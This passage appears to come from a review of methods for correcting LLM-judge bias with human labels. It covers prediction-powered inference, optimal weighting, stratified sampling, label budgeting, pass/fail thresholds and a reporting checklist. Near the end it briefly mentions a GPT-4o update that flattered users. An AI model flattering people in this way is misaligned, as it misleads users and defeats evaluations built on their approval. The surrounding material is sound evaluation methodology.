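*Operationalising Multi-Dimensional Evaluation for Conversational Agents* (Kumar M, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system like this for a retailer's chatbot. A judge processes about 50,000 exchanges a day, sorting them by what the customer wanted and scoring qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness. To check it, four trained people labelled 12,980 exchanges without knowing which judge model had scored them. The best judge model sorted the exchanges with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean no mistakes.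 The researchers leave to future work how well the judge's quality scores correlate with people's, so it is unclear how far to trust its ratings of truthfulness.

Developers often run a check like this, decide the judge is good enough and report only its scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that this discards the human labels. If the judge scored a random sample five points too high, it probably scored the rest about five points too high as well, and the developer can subtract the difference.

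Kumar M and colleagues also advise sending people the replies where the judge has low confidence or a mistake would be dangerous. This puts human effort where it can prevent the most harm, but the labelled replies no longer represent the whole set. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 replies are easy to judge and 1,000 are hard, and people label 100 easy ones and 400 hard ones. The judge's pass rate is 2 points too high on the easy replies and 20 points too high on the hard ones. Averaging over the 500 labelled replies gives an error of 16.4 points, but the error over all 10,000 is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points.

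To fix this, the developer can weight each label by one divided by the chance of picking that reply for human labelling. Each easy label then stands for 90 replies and each hard one for 2.5. The developer has to record these chances, and none can be zero. People should also label a few random easy replies, because otherwise nobody can measure the mistakes the judge makes when it is confident.

### Correcting the judge's average error

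Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this kind of correction into a general method with valid confidence intervals. For simple averages, survey statisticians already had the same formula, which they call the difference estimator. It needs a large set of comparisons that only the judge has assessed and a smaller set that both the judge and people have assessed. Each verdict counts as 1 if the new model wins and 0 if it loses, and

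estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human − judge) on the labelled set.

If the judge's win rate is too high, the first term is too high by the same amount on average, and the second term removes the excess. The estimate is therefore right on average, however biased the judge is.

Suppose an automated judge compares a new model with the current one on 10,000 prompts and prefers the new model 60% of the time. On 500 other prompts, people prefer the new model 54% of the time and the judge prefers it 59% of the time. The judge's rate was 5 points too high on those 500 prompts, so the estimated rate at which people prefer the new model is 60 − 5, or 55%.

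The precision depends on how often the judge and the people agree. Say they pick the same reply on 80% of the 500 comparisons. The disagreements must then split into 12.5% where only the judge prefers the new model and 7.5% where only the people do, which gives the 5-point gap. The difference (human − judge) is −1, 1 or 0, and its variance is 0.20 − 0.05², or 0.1975. The variance of the judge's verdicts on the large set is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error, is

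√(0.24/10,000 + 0.1975/500) = 2.05 percentage points.

The estimate from the 500 human labels alone has a standard error of √(0.54 × 0.46/500), or 2.23 points. Matching 2.05 points with human labels alone would take about 590 labels, so the automated judgements replace about 90 human labels, which would cost $90 to $900. The automated judgements would cost about $100, at just under a cent each, so the developer saves no money if human labels are at their lowest price.

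### Weighting the judge

The plain correction relies on the judge too heavily. The same estimate can be written as

human average + λ × (judge's average on the large set − judge's average on the labelled set),

with λ equal to 1. In the example, the judge favours the new model slightly less often on the labelled prompts (59%) than on the others (60%). By chance, the labelled prompts were probably a little unfavourable to the new model, so people's 54% is probably a little low. But the judge predicts people's choices imperfectly, so adding the full point is too much.

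The best weight is

λ = covariance of human and judge / [(1 + n/N) × variance of judge],

where n is the number of labelled comparisons and N the number in the large set. Here the covariance is 0.146 and the judge's variance on the labelled set is 0.242, so λ is 0.58 and the estimate is 54.6%. Its standard error is 1.81 points, the same as for about 760 human labels.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Human labels needed for the same precision |
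|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 54.0% | 49.6% to 58.4% | 500 |
| Plain correction | 55.0% | 51.0% to 59.0% | 590 |
| Best weight | 54.6% | 51.0% to 58.1% | 760 |

Based on the human labels alone, the models could be equally good, while both corrected intervals exclude that possibility. The judge's own estimate of 60% has a much narrower interval than the other three, 59% to 61%, but that interval doesn't account for the judge's bias.

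*PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose the weight λ from the data. With enough labels, the estimate is never less precise than one from the human labels alone, because λ falls to 0 if the judge is useless. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies the same technique, under the older name "control variates", to win rates.

All these intervals assume that the two sets are random samples of the same kind of prompt. They also assume that the developer hasn't tuned the judge on the labelled comparisons, which would make its errors look smaller there than they are elsewhere.

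### Why agreement is a poor guide to the saving

If automated judgements were free and unlimited, n human labels combined with the best weight would be worth

n / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automated verdicts. In the example ρ is 0.60, so the 500 labels can never be worth more than about 780, even with a billion automated judgements.

| Correlation between judge and human | Most that 500 human labels can be worth |
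|---|---|
| 0.3 | 550 |
| 0.5 | 670 |
| 0.7 | 980 |
| 0.8 | 1,390 |
| 0.9 | 2,630 |

Two judges that agree with people equally often can have very different correlations with human preferences. Suppose the new model is much better, people and the judge each prefer it 85% of the time, and they agree on 80% of comparisons, as before. The correlation is now only 0.22, and adding the judge makes 500 human labels as precise as at most about 525. Most of the agreement comes from the new model winning so often. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that for any agreement rate from 50% up to just under 100%, a judge can have no average bias and still save no labels. The developer doesn't know that the bias is zero, and measuring it can take as many labels as measuring the win rate directly.

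For two closely matched models and a judge with little bias, the correlation is roughly twice the agreement rate minus 1. In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on such pairs, which gives a correlation of 0.4. With 500 human labels and 10,000 automated judgements, the plain correction would then be only as precise as 400 human labels, which is worse than ignoring the judge. The best weight would make the estimate as precise as 590 human labels.

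Disagreement among people also limits how many labels an automated judge can save. When two labellers agree on 72% of comparisons between closely matched models, their verdicts have a correlation of 0.44. No judge's squared correlation with a single label can be higher than that, because the rest of the variation depends on which person answered. Even a perfect predictor of people's preferences would make 500 labels at most as informative as about 890 labels used alone.

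The correction is hardly worth making when the judge is poor. In the Indian health study described earlier, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.13 with people's, so combining them with 500 human ratings would give less precision than 510 human ratings alone. Hamna and colleagues paid native speakers 20 rupees, well under a US dollar, to evaluate a reply, so collecting more human ratings would have been the simpler way to gain precision.

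A developer can also try to improve the judge. Maia Polo and colleagues' method assumes that a judge's scores reflect the same underlying preference as people's ratings, but are shifted by features such as the reply's length or tone. A few human labels are enough to estimate the shifts, test whether each is real and recalibrate the scores. On data from Chatbot Arena and another benchmark, the method brought six judges' scores closer to people's ratings.

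Removing a judge's preference for a feature that people also value can widen the gap between their verdicts. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing the judge's preference for length made it worse at identifying the SummEval summaries that people rated highly, because those summaries also tended to be longer. The same adjustment helped on a dataset where people's verdicts did not favour length.

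### When the model is better than its judge

Developers most need help evaluating a new model when it can do things that older models can't, but Dorner and colleagues show that this is when automated judges save the least human labelling. If a judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model succeeds, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels can't exceed one half. An unbiased correction can therefore at most double the effective number of human labels.

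Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90 of its answers. Even if the judge catches all ten wrong answers, it also rejects ten correct ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Adding the judge's verdicts then makes a set of human labels worth at most as much as a set 1.8 times as large. If the judge's ten mistakes are instead on the ten wrong answers, it approves every answer and doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

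Without correction, such a judge can even rank models in reverse order. Suppose a judge picks the right answer to 80% of yes-or-no questions. Model A gets 85% right and model B gets 95%, and both answer correctly every question the judge gets right. On the questions the judge gets wrong, it marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. It therefore scores A at 95% and B at 85%.

In practice, savings were usually well below a factor of two. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best judges of 2024 exceeded that factor only when they assessed the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, savings came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings. With probabilities, Llama 3.1 405B slightly exceeded a factor of two when it judged a model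 about five points less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Those models are old, but the proof applies to any model, as long as the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task. With a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, a set of human labels could be as useful as one up to four times larger. Such a judge may be realistic when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example when the judge has a reference answer. It is less likely for a new kind of legal or scientific question, where the developer may still need nearly as many expert labels as without a judge.

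The limit doesn't apply to the 55% example, because the judge's 80% agreement is well above the new model's 54% win rate. A win rate near 50% is little evidence of ability, since two excellent models can each win about half of their comparisons. For preference tests between frontier models, disagreement among labellers is the more relevant limit, and at typical agreement rates it also keeps the gain below a factor of two.

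An automated judge's bias may also differ from model to model, so ten candidate versions need ten separate human-labelled samples, though each sample can be smaller than it would be without the judge.

### Which replies people should label

A developer can divide the replies into groups and draw labels from each, instead of labelling a random sample of them all. In *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) calculate a separate correction and weight for each group, then combine the results according to the groups' sizes. This helps most when the judge's errors differ between groups. In a simulation where the judge's bias differed between two halves of the data, the ordinary weighted method was barely better than human labels alone, while the stratified version was much better. When the halves were alike, stratifying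 made no difference.

Another test of the method used real summaries, which people had rated for whether the source document supported everything in them. When the summaries were grouped by the judge's score, 300 human ratings gave an estimate about as precise as 600 from a simple random sample. The method's guarantee holds only for large samples, and the developer has to set the groups in advance.

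Most of such a gain may come from the grouping itself, because grouping and correcting use much of the same information. In the 55% example, people preferred the new model in 79% of the labelled comparisons where the judge preferred it, and in 18% of the others. The judge preferred the new model in 60% of the large set. Weighting the two human rates by the judge's 60/40 split gives 0.6 × 79% + 0.4 × 18%, or 54.6%, the same as the best-weighted correction.

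In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately. They used human verdicts from three preference datasets, including HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, and on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence. They hid the verdicts, revealed a quarter of them under different designs, and compared each estimate with the result from all the verdicts.

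In the simplest design, the researchers divided the replies into ten groups by the judge's score, sampled each group in proportion to its size, and averaged the human labels, weighted by group size. Without this grouping, the squared error on the preference data was 7% to 62% higher. With grouping, even the best possible linear correction reduced the squared error by only 1% to 5%. The benefit of grouping disappeared when the researchers shuffled the judge's scores at random, so it came from the scores.

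In theory, groups in which people's verdicts vary more should get more labels. Liu and colleagues estimated this variation from the judge's confidence, with mixed results. For one question-answering system, people gave the same verdict on every answer in the five lowest-scoring groups, and moving labels away from those groups halved the squared error. For another system, the judge was almost certain that the evidence supported every answer in the top group, but people judged only 77% of them to be supported. Allocating labels by the judge's confidence cut that group's labels from 25 to 5, and the squared error rose by 72%.

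A more elaborate method sent people the cases where the judge seemed unsure. It beat random sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple grouping for only four. Another design used an early batch of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. It often improved the estimates, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. More precise scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one.

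Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling from groups and a plain weighted average of the human labels. This seems right for most teams, since it needs no fitted weights and a bad judge can't bias the result. With few labels, the groups should be larger. In one test with 100 labels, splitting each of four task categories into ten groups left 30 of the 40 groups with just two labels each, and splitting each category into five worked better.

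### Choosing the number of human labels

Kim proposes planning a hybrid evaluation like a clinical trial. The developer first works out n*, the number of labels a human-only test would need. If the judge assesses N replies, and people label a random part of those, the number of human labels needed is about

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²),

where R² is the squared correlation between human and judge. Suppose a human-only test would need 200 labels and R² is 0.7. If the judge assesses 400 replies, people need to label about 92 of them. If it assesses 2,000, they need to label 65. However many it assesses, the number never falls below n*(1 − R²), which is 60.

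An R² of 0.7 is optimistic for closely matched chat models, because disagreement between labellers typically limits it to about 0.44. With the R² of 0.36 from the earlier example, detecting a 52% win rate takes about 3,270 human comparisons instead of 4,900 if the judge assesses 50,000 comparisons. This saves $1,600 to $16,000 on labels and adds less than $500 for automated judgements.

Kim's formula can also show how many labels to collect for each kind of reply. Suppose R² is 0.8 on half of 1,000 replies and 0.3 on the other half. The fewest labels that match the precision of 200 human labels alone are then 94, with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves equally would take about 101. The saving reaches 13% in Kim's most favourable example and is about 2% when the judge is similarly good on both parts.

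The developer has to estimate R² from a pilot study, and if the pilot overestimates it by chance, the developer will collect too few labels. Kim therefore suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also assumes that human ratings are correct and come from a single rater.

### Deciding whether a model passes

Sometimes a developer needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether fewer than 10% of a model's replies are harmful. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use human labels to measure how often an automated judge flags harmful replies and how often it flags harmless ones. They then adjust the pass mark to account for the judge's mistakes.

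Suppose people find 40 harmful replies among 500. The judge flags 36 of those 40, or 90%, and 23 of the 460 harmless ones, or 5%. If exactly 10% of all replies were harmful, the judge would flag 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90%, or 13.5%. The developer runs the judge on 10,000 more replies and subtracts a safety margin from 13.5%, because both rates are estimates. Keeping the risk of wrongly passing a model to about 5% requires a margin of 1.8 points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 11.7% of them.

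After adjusting for the judge's mistakes, a flagged rate of 11.7% corresponds to a harmful rate of 7.9%. A test using only the 500 human labels would pass the model below 7.8%, so adding this apparently good judge barely raises the limit. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about how often the judge flags harmless replies. If it flagged 1% of them instead of 5%, a model with an estimated harmful rate of up to 8.7% could pass.

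On three datasets of toxic or unsafe text, the method kept the rate of wrongful passes near the intended 5%. It recognised acceptable models more often than human labels alone when the judge was good, and less often when it wasn't. Prediction-powered methods usually did better than this method, but Feng and colleagues accept that because theirs shows the developer whether a judge misses harmful replies or flags harmless ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) models the same two error rates and lets them vary between kinds of reply.

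The method handles only pass-or-fail verdicts, and its approximations become unreliable when failures are rare. If people find two harmful replies in 500, the developer knows very little about how many the judge misses. Trying several judges on the same labels and keeping the best also invalidates the 5% guarantee, so the developer needs separate data to choose the judge.

### Dividing training labels between people and models

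Developers can also split the labelling of training data between people and models. *Constitutional AI* divided it by subject, and later work that Lambert describes divided it by difficulty, with people labelling the hardest comparisons. If a developer sends 10,000 of 100,000 comparisons to people at $1 to $10 each, the human labels cost $10,000 to $100,000 instead of $100,000 to $1 million, and the automated labels for the rest add less than $900.

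The correction formulas don't help in training a reward model, because they correct an average and the reward model learns from individual labels. A developer who knows that a judge is biased towards the new model by five points still doesn't know which verdicts to reverse. The developer has to guess which ones are wrong, for example by checking whether the verdict changes when the replies swap places or whether two judges disagree.

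If people label only the comparisons the automated judge is unsure about, they miss its confident mistakes, which then enter the reward model's training data. People also disagree most on hard comparisons, so some of the money saved on easy ones may be better spent on second and third opinions about the hard ones.

### What the correction leaves in place

Correction moves the estimate towards the human labellers' average verdict, including their mistakes. If an automated judge detects invented references that hurried labellers miss, the correction treats its correct verdicts as errors and removes their effect. A hybrid evaluation based on users' preferences, run before the GPT-4o update, would have measured their approval more precisely but would not have revealed the flattery to OpenAI.

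The choice of human raters can matter more than the formula used to combine their ratings with an automated judge's. SummEval's experts and crowdworkers rated the same summaries so differently that correcting the same judge's scores to match the experts would give a different result from correcting them to match the crowdworkers, though each result would have a valid confidence interval.

The usual intervals also do not account for the similarity between one person's judgements. If five people supply 100 labels each, with the same correlation of 0.05 as in the earlier example, the interval should be more than twice as wide as the usual one. *EuroExec* (2026), a study of expert judgements on management tasks, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. It adds that testing newer models becomes impractical as the organisation loses access to the original experts.

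### A reporting checklist

To let another team repeat a hybrid evaluation, a developer should publish:

- The exact versions of the models compared, their settings and system prompts, and how many other versions the developer tested.
- The prompts and replies, where the prompts came from, and which users or tasks they represent. If the prompts are private, a public subset with its own results lets outsiders repeat at least part of the work.
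- The question people answered, their full instructions, and the rule for ties.
- How many people took part, how the developer recruited, trained and paid them, and whether they could see the judge's verdict.
- Every individual label with an anonymous code for the person who gave it, including repeated judgements of the same replies.
- The judge's name and version, the dates it ran, its prompt template and settings, the order in which it saw the replies, and what happened to malformed answers.
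- The rule for choosing which replies people labelled, with each reply's chance of selection, the size of any groups, and any pilot labels.
- A table of how often people and the judge each chose each model on the labelled set, for every pair of models. From this, a reader can work out the agreement rate, the bias and the correlation.
- The formula and weight used to combine the verdicts, and whether the developer fixed them before seeing the human labels.
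- The human-only, judge-only and combined results side by side, with intervals that allow for several labels from the same person.
- The code that turns the raw verdicts into the published result.
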